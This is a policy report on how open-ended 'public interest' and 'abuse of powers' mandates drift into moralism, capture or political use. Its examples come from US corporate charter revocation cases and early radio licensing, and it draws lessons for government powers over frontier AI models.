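# How broad public welfare mandates drift toward moralism or capture, and what this means for AI safety law

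## What an open-ended mandate is and what counts as drift

A speed limit forbids a specific act, so drivers and police need to know little more than the limit and the car's speed to tell whether someone is breaking the law. Since 1927, however, American federal officials have granted and renewed broadcasting licences based on whether doing so serves the "public convenience, interest, or necessity." Because this standard doesn't specify any acts, the officials must decide what the public interest is.

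An open-ended mandate empowers officials to act on the basis of a general good or evil, such as the public interest, good moral character or the abuse of powers, rather than a defined act or harm. American legislatures have given such mandates to attorneys general, licensing boards and federal commissions. Officials have used them against the harms that legislators had in mind, but also to police manners, shelter the trades they regulate and punish critics.

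Statutes often mix definite and open terms. In Minnesota, the attorney general may sue to end a corporation's charter, the state grant that brings it into legal existence, on any of five grounds listed in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Corporate Charter, Vacation* (2023). One ground, that the corporation exercises a privilege the law never gave it, is fairly definite, while another is the more open "abuse of its powers". The attorney general must sue "in every case of public interest" where there is reason to believe the state can prove one of the grounds. The state must still prove its case in court, but the section defines neither abuse nor the public interest, and the attorney general makes the first judgement about both.

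### Why legislatures leave the terms open

Drafters usually know that they are leaving something unsettled. When Gluck and Bressman (2013) surveyed 137 congressional staff members about how they draft federal statutes, 99% said that the need for consensus produces ambiguous wording. For example, legislators who cannot agree on a list of corporate misdeeds can still agree to prohibit "abuse". Staff also cited the complexity of the subject (93%), lack of time (92%) and a wish to leave the decision to an agency (91%), and 77% said that drafters sometimes do not know the best answer. The survey covered ambiguity in general, most of it narrower than a phrase like "the public interest", so the figures are better evidence of why drafters leave wording ambiguous than of how often Congress writes open-ended mandates.

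Almost all of the same staff members (99%) meant agencies to settle the details of implementation, but only 28% meant them to settle major policy questions. An official may therefore treat an open phrase as permission to decide a major question when the people who wrote it expected officials to fill in details.

Changing technology is another reason to write a mandate in open-ended terms. The U.S. Supreme Court case *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the federal regulator of broadcasting and telecommunications, used to subsidise basic communications services. Congress had described those services as an "evolving level". The majority observed that if Congress had instead promised a landline in every home, the programme would have become obsolete long ago. The same point holds more generally in a formal model presented in Caltech's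 *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Seminar in Political Economy*, where a fixed statute has different effects as the world changes and delegating to an autonomous agency lets government keep up.

Lawyers call a precise law a rule and an open-ended one a standard. In *Rules versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges their conduct afterwards. He also points out that a standard gets its content only after people have acted. Under an open-ended mandate, the official who supplies that content is often the one who wants to use the power.

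### Police power, delegation and the "intelligible principle"

The legal starting point for the American states is the police power, a state's general authority to regulate for health, safety, morals and welfare. According to Legarre's *The Historical Background of the Police Power*, Chief Justice John Marshall coined the term in 1827. The idea is older and was never confined to physical harm. The encyclopedia entry *State Police Power* quotes the English jurist William Blackstone, who in 1769 described public police as binding people to "propriety, good neighborhood, and good manners". Courts have declined to set firm limits on the power. In *Berman v. Parker*, a mid-century case about urban blight, the Supreme Court said that public safety, health, morality, peace and quiet, and law and order "merely illustrate the scope of the power".

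Morals have thus been on the list from the beginning. Rodriguez (2024), in *The Shape of the Police Power in the Modern Era*, recounts that courts long upheld virtually any morals law that a legislature had properly enacted. In the later twentieth century, cities instead defended their restrictions on nude dancing and adult cinemas by pointing to "secondary effects" such as crime and falling property values, and the Supreme Court accepted the argument. Rodriguez thinks moral disapproval was still the main motive. If he is right, an official who dislikes some conduct can usually restate the dislike as a claim about harm, so such claims should be judged by the evidence for them.

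The law of delegation also applies, because officials, not legislators, exercise these powers. Article I of the US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and the Supreme Court has long held that Congress may not delegate it. But Congress may leave officials some discretion in carrying out a statute if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow, a test that dates from 1928. The Court restated the test in 2025, saying that Congress must make clear the general policy the agency is to pursue and the limits of its authority, and must give more guidance when the power affects the whole economy than when it concerns a narrow technical matter.

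The Supreme Court has struck down only two provisions under the nondelegation doctrine, both in 1935. One let the president ban the transport of petroleum products but gave no criterion for when he should. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for trade and industry across the country. Statutes that told agencies to set "just and reasonable" rates, or to regulate in the "public interest", survived. The *Harvard Law Review*, in its comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), called the doctrine "remarkably lax". A post on the law blog Notice & Comment suggests that the Court is losing interest in tightening it, probably because the justices have found other tools. They have stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. They have also developed a "major questions" doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it decides something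 of great importance.

The principle has more effect when judges interpret a statute than when they decide whether to strike it down. The 2025 majority repeated an old holding that the words "public interest" in a regulatory statute take their meaning from that statute's purposes and do not mean the general public welfare. On this reading, an open-ended mandate has limits even if its own wording states none, and a court can look for them in the rest of the act. A numerical limit is not always stricter than a verbal one. The challengers in the case wanted a definite limit on what the FCC could collect from telecommunications carriers. The majority replied that a ceiling of $5 trillion would meet their demand and restrain nobody, whereas the statute's word "sufficient" forbids collecting much more than the programmes cost.

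### Drift and three kinds of misuse

In this report, drift means a lasting change in what a mandate is used for, away from the harm it was created to prevent, without a new decision by the legislature. Congress aimed the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 at business trusts "in restraint of trade", but corporations then persuaded federal courts that union organising was in restraint of trade too. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015), the source of this example, calls this kind of redirection "conversion" and uses "drift" for a rule that stays the same while circumstances change, such as a minimum wage that inflation erodes.

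Moralism occurs when officials use a mandate to punish conduct or opinions they think improper, without showing the harm the mandate addresses. For instance, Pennsylvania's liquor law banned "lewd, immoral, or improper entertainment" wherever a licensee sold alcohol, until 2006, when a federal appeals court found the ban so broad that it might apply to a theatre serving drinks at the interval. The court worried about a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful conduct because they fear a sanction, even if none is ever imposed.

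Capture is the use of a mandate to benefit the industry or profession it regulates, usually by keeping competitors out. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) judge that the American case closest to being proven is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct federal agency that controlled entry into the airline business. Even there, they find the evidence of the airlines' role incomplete. They also argue that capture comes in degrees. In what they call weak capture, industry influence makes regulation worse than it should be, but the public is still better off than with no regulation.

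Political use occurs when officeholders use a mandate to reward allies or punish critics. It differs from capture because it benefits whoever holds office and may well harm the regulated industry. In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said that a monologue by the television host Jimmy Kimmel was incompatible with broadcasters' public interest obligations and added, "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". Kane, in *The FCC Has No Mandate to Police Speech in the 'Public Interest'*, took this as a threat to station licences.

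Drift is a lasting change in how a power is used. It can occur without moralism, capture or political use, which describe what someone does with a power, and each of these can occur without drift. Pennsylvania's legislature wrote "immoral" into the liquor law itself, so an official who enforced it against a dancer was moralising without drifting. An official who threatens a broadcaster once can be using a power politically, but this amounts to drift only if such threats become an established practice.

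### Telling drift from adaptation

An open-ended mandate is meant to extend to new matters. Five questions help distinguish a legitimate extension from drift.

1. **What harm did the legislature create the power to prevent?** The answer should come from the statute and its history. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, proposes to measure the public interest in just this way, by what Congress has enacted, the president has signed and the courts have upheld.
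2. **Does the new use address that harm?** The official should be able to point to evidence of it. Distaste in the language of safety does not count.
3. **Who benefits?** If the main winners are established firms or the official's own party, the use needs a closer look. Benefit alone settles nothing, however. Carpenter and Moss point out that an industry may gain by coincidence, by an agency's mistake or as a by-product of good regulation, and they ask for evidence that policy moved away from the public interest and that the industry deliberately helped to move it.
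4. **Would the official apply it equally to friends?** The best evidence is a comparable case in which an ally did the same thing. A selective record suggests political use, although an even-handed one does not rule out moralism, since a licensing board can be prudish towards everybody.
5. **Did the legislature approve?** An amendment or a fresh statute counts. Silence counts for little, because a law can survive through inertia, or because the American system makes any law hard to change.

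The FCC's subsidy fund looks like adaptation, but it might be called capture if we asked only who benefits, which shows why the questions need to be asked together. Carriers pay into the fund, but many also receive money from it, and their lawyer told the Supreme Court that they benefit "quite considerably". An association of carriers owns the private company that administers it. However, Congress created the programme to bring communications to people whom the market would leave out, and the FCC may add a newer service only if it is essential, affordable and already in wide use. Every carrier contributes the same percentage of the revenue that counts towards the fund. Congress itself rewrote the scheme in 1996, with more detailed instructions than before. Using the Sherman Act against unions does not look like adaptation, because Congress had legislated against collusion among businesses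 and the new use helped corporations against their workers.

Three justices dissented in the FCC case, reading the phrase "evolving level" as letting the agency redefine the programme however it saw fit. Their objection shows a limit of the test. If a legislature sets no purpose, later officials cannot drift from one, so the complaint has to be about the statute itself.

### What well-known abuses cannot show

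The historical evidence comes from four American fields: the revocation of corporate charters, broadcast licensing, professional licensing and consumer protection. In each, officials held an open-ended power for decades, and their use of it led to a public dispute. This report uses these fields because the disputes produced court rulings, hearings and histories that make it possible to see changes in how the power was used. Choosing fields this way also biases the sample towards mandates that ran into trouble.

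Research on capture has the same bias. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon become attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Olney argued that the railroads could make use of it. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as proof that the railroads had captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it proves only that one interested observer expected something like capture. They conclude that scholars now know much more about how regulation fails than about the conditions under which it succeeds.

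Proper use of an open-ended mandate leaves little record, as when an attorney general looks into a complaint and decides not to sue, or a commission renews a licence without comment. Some of the worst uses also go unrecorded, since a broadcaster who drops a programme after a private warning may never tell anyone. A collection of famous abuses therefore cannot show how often open-ended mandates drift, or whether they do more damage than precise laws would have done. The cases can show how drift happened and, in some of them, what stopped it. Theories disagree about why some mandates drifted and others did not.

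Governments now hold or are considering open-ended powers over frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Nobody can list in advance all the harms these models might cause. The question is whether officials will use those powers only against the dangers that justified them, and which safeguards with acceptable drawbacks would hold them to that.

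## Revoking corporate charters for abuse of powers

People who want to form a corporation need a charter from a state. The charter lets them own property, make contracts and go to court under a single name, and it lets the organisation outlive its founders. American states have always kept the right to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses it. Of the four fields in which officials have long held open-ended mandates, this one has the oldest law. It also has the harshest penalty, because a business or charity that loses its charter ceases to exist in law.

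In the early republic, legislatures granted corporate charters one at a time. *Antimonopoly and State Regulation of Corporations in the Gilded Age* (Lamoreaux, 2023) describes how politicians gave them to supporters and withheld them from opponents. Public anger at this favouritism led most states to adopt general laws that let anyone who met the conditions incorporate. By 1880, the constitutions of 24 of the 38 states banned special charters.

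The reform made access fairer, but it also made abuse harder to recognise. A company chartered to build a railroad has plainly failed if it builds none. Justice Young recounts in *Paxton v. Annunciation House, Inc.* (Texas Supreme Court, 2025) that once companies took out charters for general business purposes, failure to carry out the charter's purpose largely faded as a ground for revoking it. Misuse was the main ground left, but a judge can learn little about misuse from a charter that allows almost any business, and has to look to other laws or to some idea of the public good.

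### How a state takes a charter back

The traditional procedure is quo warranto (Latin for "by what authority"), in which the state demands that a corporation or officeholder show its right to the powers it exercises. Young traces it to Edward I of England, who used it in the thirteenth century to recover royal privileges and their profits from the barons. Barons lost any privilege that they had misused or could not prove was theirs. In 1683, during a period of friction with the colonists, the court of Charles II used the same action to revoke the charter of the Massachusetts Bay Colony. The American states later inherited quo warranto, which rulers had long used against political opponents.

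The state's attorney general normally brings the suit. Section 284 of Delaware's corporation law, *Revocation or forfeiture of charter; proceedings*, lets the attorney general ask the Court of Chancery, the state's court for corporate disputes, to revoke a charter. The grounds are "abuse, misuse or nonuse of its corporate powers, privileges or franchises". A franchise is a privilege that only the state can grant, but the section defines none of these words. Its one fixed limit is that the attorney general cannot sue a company for nonuse in its first two years. The section now also figures in arguments about the AI company OpenAI.

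Other states use similar language. In the 1880s a New York corporation could lose its charter if it had "become liable to be dissolved by the abuse of its powers". Under the Texas constitution of 1876, the attorney general must seek forfeiture "whenever sufficient cause exists". Procedures vary more than the wording. In Texas the attorney general needed a judge's permission to file the suit that Young considered. Under the Ohio Revised Code, only the state's supreme court or a court of appeals can hear a quo warranto case.

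Attorneys general therefore have wide discretion. Nolette (2012), in *Litigating the "Public Interest" in the Gilded Age*, points out that most states moved from appointing to electing their attorneys general, beginning in the Jacksonian era in the early nineteenth century. An elected attorney general answers to voters rather than to the governor or legislature. Most also had broad powers from English common law, which they could use in the name of the "public interest" without waiting for a statute. Nolette thinks this suited them to represent the general public against powerful companies. But an elected attorney general may also have to decide what counts as abuse shortly before running for election.

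Under Judge Finch's test in *People v. North River Sugar Refining Co*, an 1890 decision of New York's highest court, the state must prove at trial that the corporation exceeded or abused its powers and that this threatened or harmed the public welfare. The wrong must be serious, and a purely private quarrel does not qualify, because private parties can bring their own lawsuits. The state need not wait for the damage to happen, however. In the 1889 trial ruling in the same case, Barrett relied on the rule that an act is enough if it is by its nature likely to injure the public.

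If the state wins, it does not get the corporation's property. Under Delaware's section 284, the court can appoint trustees or receivers to wind up the business and make any orders that are "just and equitable" about the assets and the rights of stockholders and creditors. According to a note printed with Barrett's ruling, New York's highest court had just settled that a corporation's property rights and contracts survive its dissolution, and that the state cannot destroy them without compensation. Barrett made the sugar company's receiver deposit all money with a trust company and draw on it only by court order.

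If a solvent business loses its charter, its shareholders may recover much of their money and start again in another form. Members of a charity or campaigning group own no shares, so they mainly stand to lose the organisation itself.

### The sugar trust and Standard Oil

The most important uses of the power came in the late nineteenth century, against the trusts. These trusts let competing companies come under one management when the law did not allow them to buy each other's shares. The sugar trust, formed in 1887, took in every refinery in New York and nearly all those in the rest of the country. Under a secret deed, each refinery that was not already a corporation became one, and the shareholders of all the companies handed their shares to a board of eleven men in exchange for certificates entitling them to part of the pooled profits. The board chose every company's directors and could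 close any refinery.

One of the refineries the trust closed belonged to the North River Sugar Refining Company. The company's shareholders voted to join the trust in April 1887, tried to withdraw in November, and three weeks later sold all their shares for $325,000 to John Searles, a member of the trust's board, who became the company's president and shut the refinery. The board still issued certificates worth $700,000, less a 15 per cent reserve, in exchange for the company's shares, and it paid a dividend on the certificates.

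New York's attorney general sued to dissolve the company. Its lawyers argued that the shareholders had joined the trust as individuals and that the company had done nothing. Both courts rejected this defense. Finch compared it to separating the soul from the body, admitting the sins of the body and declaring the soul pure. He held that when every shareholder and director takes part in a scheme that changes how the company operates, the company has acted, even if its board never passed a resolution.

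The two courts gave different reasons for dissolving it. Barrett held that corporations may not form a partnership with each other without the legislature's permission, and that the trust amounted to one. He also held that the trust tended to prevent competition and control prices, which would have been unlawful even if the refiners had been private individuals. He thought the first ground sufficient but felt bound to decide the second because the lawyers had argued it fully. Finch upheld the dissolution on the partnership ground alone, calling it "needless to advance into the wider discussion over monopolies and competition".

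Finch's reason was easier to apply in later cases because lawyers could check whether a company had surrendered control to an outside board, and did not have to decide how much competition the economy needs. New York also had a statute allowing manufacturing companies to merge on certain conditions, including a limit on the new company's capital to the fair value of the old ones. The refiners had ignored the statute. The legislature had already said what kind of combination it would accept, and the court could use that to give "abuse" a definite meaning. Finch did ask whether the public was harmed, but he inferred most of the harm from the breach itself. He reasoned that the state charters companies for the public's benefit, so it loses something when they stop acting independently.

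Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, came across the Standard Oil trust agreement in print after New York senators had made the heads of the trusts disclose such documents. He sued to dissolve the Ohio company. The arrangement was the same as in the sugar trust. By the time of the case, trustees based in New York City held 34,993 of the company's 35,000 shares, and its directors held the other seven. In *State v. Standard Oil Co* (1892), Judge Minshall found that the company had exceeded its powers and that the trust's object was "a virtual monopoly" of the petroleum business. He allowed that the trust might have improved oil and made it cheaper, but said that what mattered in law was what monopolies usually do.

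Standard Oil nevertheless kept its charter because the state sued too late. An Ohio statute required the state to sue for forfeiture within five years of the offending act, and the trust agreements dated from 1882. Watson argued that the state had not known about them until late 1889. Minshall answered that ignorance does not extend the deadline unless the defendant has committed fraud, which the state had not alleged. The same statute gave the state twenty years to challenge a company's use of a power it did not have. The court therefore took away only the power to make and carry out the trust agreement. It warned the company against letting the trustees vote their shares or paying them dividends.

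Lamoreaux reports that Standard Oil evaded the order. She explains that other states usually won their suits against companies in trusts because prosecutors had to show only that the agreement went beyond the charter, not how far it restrained trade. But these wins did not keep the companies apart for long, because from 1888 New Jersey let one corporation own another, and most of the combinations gradually reorganised there.

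In both cases the attorneys general used the power for close to its original purpose. The states had granted charters on terms meant to keep companies separate and limited, the companies had evaded those terms, and the likely victims were buyers of sugar and oil. The application was new, but the law was meant to prevent this kind of harm, so this was adaptation rather than drift.

### Why enforcement varied between states

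Attorneys general in different states had much the same power and used it very differently. Lamoreaux finds that enforcement depended on each state's internal politics. It was weak in the Northeast, where most of the combinations had their headquarters, and strongest and longest-lasting in the West, where farmers' groups had more power. Historians used to argue that states gave up prosecuting trusts because companies could take their charters to New Jersey or their factories elsewhere. Lamoreaux argues instead that the states most likely to cut back on prosecutions were those where large firms had the most money tied up in plant, and so were least able to leave.

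New York did little after the sugar case. The state senate's inquiry of 1888 had collected evidence about combinations in rubber, envelopes, glass, furniture and several other trades, but the attorney general, Charles Tabor, seems to have followed up on none of it. He did not mention his victory over the sugar trust as an achievement in his annual report. One of his successors, the Republican John Davies, took action against the American Ice Company in 1900. Several leading Democrats in New York City had invested in the company, and the Republican governor, Theodore Roosevelt, was using the connection against them. Lamoreaux suspects that Davies had a political motive, because he was much more reluctant to act in cases without one. But the complaint had substance. A court convicted the company under the state's antitrust law in 1909, and the state expelled it two years later.

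Illinois's attorneys general were willing to act but had few resources. In the mid-1880s the office consisted of the attorney general, one clerk and a messenger shared with the supreme court's reporter. When the state sued the Chicago Gas Trust in 1888, a citizens' association helped pay for the case. The office later turned its attention to alcohol. Lamoreaux searched the attorney general's report for 1907 and 1908 and found no references to antitrust and almost a hundred to "anti-saloon".

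Kansas attorneys general were just as busy with alcohol cases, but they continued to prosecute trusts for decades. The legislature had required county attorneys to prosecute, and those who didn't could be fined, imprisoned or removed from office. Enforcement also brought in money. After winning its quo warranto suit against Standard Oil in 1911, the state collected fines of $500 in each of fifty counties, a total of $25,000, which was about what the attorney general's entire office would cost in 1920.

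Lamoreaux relies heavily on attorneys general's reports about their own work, and as elected officials they had reason to boast. If passive officials simply wrote less, the reports would exaggerate the differences between active and passive offices. But she also uses court decisions, budgets and statutes, which support the same account. She describes a balance of interests in New York, not a plan by the trusts to control the attorney general, so her evidence does not show capture there. It does show that an open-ended mandate can go unused for years in one state and be used actively in another, with no change in its wording to explain the difference.

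### A drinking club and a segregationist association

Attorneys general have also used charter revocation against much smaller targets. In 1958 Delaware's attorney general, Joseph Donald Craven, sued to revoke the charter of the Fifth Ward Republican Club in Wilmington. Its founders had set it up in 1936 to give charity to its members, instil "sound moral, and social principles" and support the Republican Party. Craven alleged that it did none of this, that its president ran it for his own profit, and that it mainly sold alcohol on Sundays, on holidays and after midnight, when sales were illegal.

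In *Craven v. Fifth Ward Republican Club* (1958), Chancellor Seitz had to decide only whether to stop the club's illegal alcohol sales while the case went on. The state's liquor commission had found the club's president guilty of illegal sales four times in seven years, and another charge was pending. Seitz said the four findings alone would not have been enough. But the president had refused to answer questions about recent sales for fear of incriminating himself, and there was little sign that the club did anything its charter described. Seitz ordered the club to stop selling alcohol during prohibited hours. He did not rule on whether it should lose its charter, though he said serious and continued crimes by a corporation's agents could well amount to misuse.

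The club's lawyer objected that the attorney general should enforce criminal law in the criminal courts. Seitz replied that the legislature had given his court power over charters and that the court could deal with any attempt to misuse that power. The evidence was about illegal drinking and the order covered nothing else, although the club's name makes the case look political. The attorney general was relying on a statute that banned specific sales at specific times, so the suit was not an example of moralism.

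An earlier Delaware case involved much greater harm, but the court did less. The National Association for the Advancement of White People, a group opposed to racial integration, incorporated in Delaware in December 1953. The following September, white residents of Milford protested the admission of eleven Black students to the local high school, and the school closed. The association's president, Bryant Bowles, then held meetings in the area, and the association urged parents to keep their children home. When the school reopened, only about a third of the students attended for the first three days.

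The attorney general, H. Albert Young, sued to revoke the association's charter, accusing it of stirring up racial hatred, intimidating school boards and encouraging parents to break the school attendance law. He asked for an immediate order stopping all its activities until the trial. In *Young v. National Ass'n for Advance. of White People*, Vice Chancellor Marvel (1954) refused. He wrote that the order would shut the association down as completely as a final judgment, so he could grant it only if there was no real defence. He found that the association had exceeded its charter powers and had taken an active part in trying to get people to break the attendance law. But the boycott had already achieved its aim, so it no longer threatened attendance, and the state had not shown clear fraud or any imminent breach of other laws.

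This reasoning helped the association because it had succeeded quickly, but it followed from the kind of order Young wanted. A judge grants such an order to prevent future injury, not to punish a past one. More broadly, Marvel observed that courts in forfeiture cases are reluctant to rely on their own view of what harms the general welfare, and look for a sustained course of "fraud, immorality or violations of statutory law". He thought a court should hesitate to judge "controversial words and actions". But he also rejected the association's request to dismiss the case, so the attorney general could still try to have the charter revoked.

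The word "immorality" in Marvel's list leaves room for moralism. His main example was an Indiana hotel company that lost its charter for running a gambling house. In Delaware's own, more mundane precedent, the Decimo Club had lost its charter because it incorporated as a non-profit even though making profits was one of its main purposes.

### The campaigns against the NAACP

Within two years, Alabama and Texas were using similar powers against the other side of the same conflict. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the leading organisation behind the lawsuits against segregation, was chartered in New York, so Alabama and Texas could not revoke its charter, but they could try to expel it. Lamoreaux explains that the Supreme Court had long let a state set the terms on which corporations from other states could operate there. In the 1920s, Kansas had used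 this power to keep out the Ku Klux Klan, a Georgia corporation.

Alabama's attorney general, John Patterson, sued the NAACP in 1956 on the formal ground that it had never registered as an out-of-state corporation, although it had been active in Alabama since 1918. A state judge ordered the NAACP to stop operating before it had a chance to be heard, and also barred it from registering, the obvious remedy. The state then demanded the names of its members. When the NAACP refused, the judge fined it $100,000 for contempt.

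In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) the US Supreme Court threw out the fine. It accepted that members had faced threats, violence and the loss of their jobs when their names became known, and held that the state had no sufficient reason to make the association identify its members. But the Court did not decide whether Alabama could expel the NAACP, and the ban remained. After further appeals the state judge finally held a hearing and made the ban permanent. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed his decision in 1964. By then Alabama's charges included the NAACP's support for the Montgomery bus boycott and its help for Black students trying to enter the University of Alabama. The Court held that none of the charges could justify expelling the association.

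Texas also sued the NAACP in 1956. The state's attorney general, John Ben Shepperd, accused the association of soliciting lawsuits, engaging in politics and failing to pay business tax. A judge in Tyler stopped its work throughout the state. The final judgment, in 1957, let it operate again but barred it from soliciting lawsuits.

The Alabama case shows that a definite legal requirement can serve a political purpose as easily as a vague one. The NAACP had failed to register, and the state could show this without any theory of the public interest. But an official who cared about registration would have let the association register. Alabama used the requirement politically by attaching the severest penalty to a minor fault and preventing the NAACP from correcting it. Kansas used much the same legal power against the Klan, which makes the comparison awkward for anyone who approves of what Kansas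 did. The Klan's record of violence distinguishes the two cases, but a state that relies only on a paperwork violation never has to prove violence.

### Texas since 2024

Annunciation House, a Catholic charity in El Paso, has sheltered migrants and homeless people since 1976, regardless of their immigration status. On 7 February 2024, three officials from the office of the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, arrived at one of its shelters and asked to see a range of internal records immediately. They said that if the charity refused, it could lose its right to do business and face a criminal penalty. The charity's lawyer offered to respond within thirty days. Paxton's office gave the charity until the next day, and the charity went to court.

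Paxton responded by asking the court for permission to file a quo warranto suit to revoke the charity's charter. He first argued that it had failed to hand over the records. In later filings he accused it of "systematic conduct that constitutes illegal alien harboring and operation of a stash house" (a building where smugglers hide people). He also asked for an order closing the shelters in the meantime.

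The state argued that it was enforcing criminal law. Two sections of the Texas penal code make harbouring and running a stash house crimes, and a corporation has no right to use its charter to commit crimes. This is a serious argument. Seitz had said much the same about the Republican club in Delaware, and proving a crime requires less of a judge than weighing a general claim that a charity has harmed the public interest.

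The trial judge rejected it, holding that the alleged conduct would not be illegal harbouring even if the state proved all of it. He relied on a federal appeals court's 2017 reading of the Texas statute, which held that the law targets hiding people from the authorities and that giving them housing or social services is not enough to violate it. He also ruled that federal immigration law overrode the two penal sections, that they were too vague to apply to Annunciation House, and that the suit would violate the state's religious freedom law. He also struck down the statute that authorised the records request.

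In May 2025 the Texas Supreme Court reversed the judge's ruling. Young wrote that the state constitution authorized the attorney general to file the suit, that the judge had been wrong to hold the Texas statutes unconstitutional, and that blocking the case was premature at best. The court did not find that Annunciation House had harboured anyone or that it should lose its charter. Young wrote that it was "too early for us, or for any court, to express a view" on the merits. It was still unclear whether the case would end quickly or go to trial, and whether the religious freedom law would affect the outcome.

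Paxton brought other, similar suits. In 2024 he sued FIEL Houston, an immigrant rights group that had criticised Donald Trump and Texas's immigration laws, and accused it of breaking the federal tax rule that bars charities from taking part in election campaigns. Texas also sued the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), a Muslim civil rights organisation that the state's governor had designated a terrorist group in November 2025.

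Some of the evidence suggests that this power was used politically. All three organisations were unpopular with the politicians who ran the state, and the main accusation against Annunciation House came only after the dispute over records had begun. Neither fact proves a political motive, since prosecutors often revise a complaint as they learn more. Better evidence would be whether Paxton sued a comparable organisation that did the same things but was on good terms with him.

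The legal weakness in the state's position was that it sought the penalty before anyone had established the crime. In Delaware, Craven could point to four findings of guilt and a statute whose meaning nobody disputed. In El Paso, the parties disagreed about both what the charity had done and whether the penal code prohibited it. A criminal prosecution would have answered those questions under a stricter standard of proof, before the charity's existence was at stake.

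### What the severity of the penalty does

By contrast, Delaware acted against Backpage after the company had pleaded guilty to crimes. Backpage was a classified advertising website that people used to sell sex, including with trafficked children. In April 2018 federal agents seized the site, and the company pleaded guilty to human trafficking in Texas and to a federal money laundering conspiracy. Later that year, the Delaware authorities had its companies there cancelled. By then the crimes were beyond dispute and the business had already stopped operating.

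In 2020 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association (NRA), the country's best-known gun rights group, alleging that its executives had spent tens of millions of dollars improperly. James had called the NRA a terrorist organisation while running for office. In March 2022 Justice Joel Cohen ruled that she could not seek dissolution. He reasoned that the alleged misconduct had hurt the association and its members, not the public at large, the same distinction Finch had drawn in 1890. Cohen was also concerned about the members' rights of speech and assembly, and thought that narrower remedies could deal with the wrongdoing. He let the rest of the suit continue. In 2024 a jury found that the NRA's former chief executive, Wayne LaPierre, had misused its money and ordered him to repay more than $4 million.

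Judges have thus tended to prefer remedies short of dissolution. Finch, who did dissolve a company, wrote that the state must have "clear and abundant reason", since so much property and business is tied to a corporation. Minshall took one power away from Standard Oil but let it keep its charter. Seitz banned sales at certain hours, and Cohen left James to pursue the executives. This caution protects employees, creditors and members who did nothing wrong. It also means that an attorney general has little chance of dissolving a large, solvent and law-abiding corporation.

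Revocation is easier to seek against organisations that few people depend on or that many people dislike. North River was a closed refinery when New York sued it, and the working refineries in the trust kept their charters. Later targets were mostly clubs, charities and campaigning groups. Famous cases exaggerate this pattern, because states also cancel charters for routine reasons that get little attention. Kansas, for instance, passed a law in 1911 to remove dormant and delinquent corporations. But since the age of the trusts, the defendant has rarely been a major company in cases where officials had to argue about what "abuse" means.

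Rare use also leaves the law unsettled. Young noted that his court had not considered the nature of quo warranto for more than a century. He also found some evidence that the Texans who wrote the power into their constitution in 1876 expected attorneys general to use it regularly, since one delegate had worried that the duty would overburden the office. If attorneys general had done so, courts would have decided more cases on what counts as sufficient cause, and a charity that received a demand for its records could better judge its chances.

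An attorney general can also gain from such a suit without winning it. John Dawson of Kansas wrote in 1912 that the state's known readiness to prosecute had kept companies from breaking the antitrust law. Deterring price-fixing is a benefit, but the same threat can make a charity or campaigning group give up lawful work, and a favourable ruling may come too late to help. Fifteen months after officials demanded Annunciation House's records, the courts had settled only that the attorney general could file his suit. Alabama kept the NAACP out for eight years, even though the group won in the Supreme Court four times between 1958 and 1964.

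## Radio and television licensing in the public interest, 1927 to 1987

American broadcasting licences expire every few years, and since 1927 broadcasters seeking renewal have had to satisfy a federal commission that renewal would serve the public interest. By contrast, a state that wants to dissolve a corporation has to prove abuse in court.

### Interference and a borrowed phrase

When Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912, it assumed the airwaves had room for everyone. Operators needed a licence from the Secretary of Commerce, but he had no power to refuse them one. Herbert Hoover, who held the post for most of the 1920s, tried to keep stations apart by assigning each a wavelength. One court ruled in 1923 that he could not refuse an application, and another ruled in 1926 that he could not hold a station to its wavelength. According to *Documents of American Broadcasting* (Kahn, 1978),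 some 200 new stations then went on the air, existing ones changed frequency and raised their power as they liked, and many listeners could no longer get a reliable signal.

Congress responded in February 1927 with a new Radio Act. The Act created a five-member Federal Radio Commission, which the FCC replaced in 1934, and required it to license stations according to "public convenience, interest, or necessity", without defining the words. Krasnow and Goodman (1998), in *The "Public Interest" Standard*, retell a story from Senator Clarence Dill, who helped write the Act. The drafters could not agree on a test until a young lawyer on loan from the Interstate Commerce Commission suggested the phrase, and Dill thought it "sounded pretty good". The phrase came from railway law, where officials had used similar words to decide matters such as whether a company could build a new line, but never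 to judge the content of speech.

The rest of the Act shows more clearly what worried Congress. *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003) shows from the debates that, besides interference, many legislators feared that a few companies would control what the country heard. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas warned in 1926 that American politics would be "largely at the mercy of those who operate these stations". Congress denied licences to companies that a court had found guilty of monopolising radio, and required a station that gave time to one political candidate to offer the same to rivals. It also gave the commission no "power of censorship", though the same section banned "obscene, indecent, or profane language".

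The commissioners first tried to explain the phrase at length in August 1928. They refused to define it because no definition could cover every future case. Instead, they said they would compare stations and keep those that gave the best service. Some of their preferences were technical, such as a steady frequency, but others were closer to taste. They disapproved of city stations that mostly played phonograph records, which listeners could buy for themselves, and of rival broadcasters who spent their airtime abusing each other. They also claimed the right to consider an applicant's character. The Supreme Court later held that the phrase was not "too indefinite for fair enforcement".

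### Why renewal gives officials leverage

Under the 1927 Act the commission had to grant a licence if it found that doing so would serve the public interest, and had to offer a hearing before refusing one. A broadcasting licence could last three years at most, and the early ones usually lasted ninety days. To revoke a licence before it expired, the commission generally needed a specific ground, such as a false statement in the application or a breach of its rules. At renewal the commission needed no such ground, and the station had to show again that licensing it would serve the public interest. A federal appeals court confirmed in 1931 that the station bore the burden of proof.

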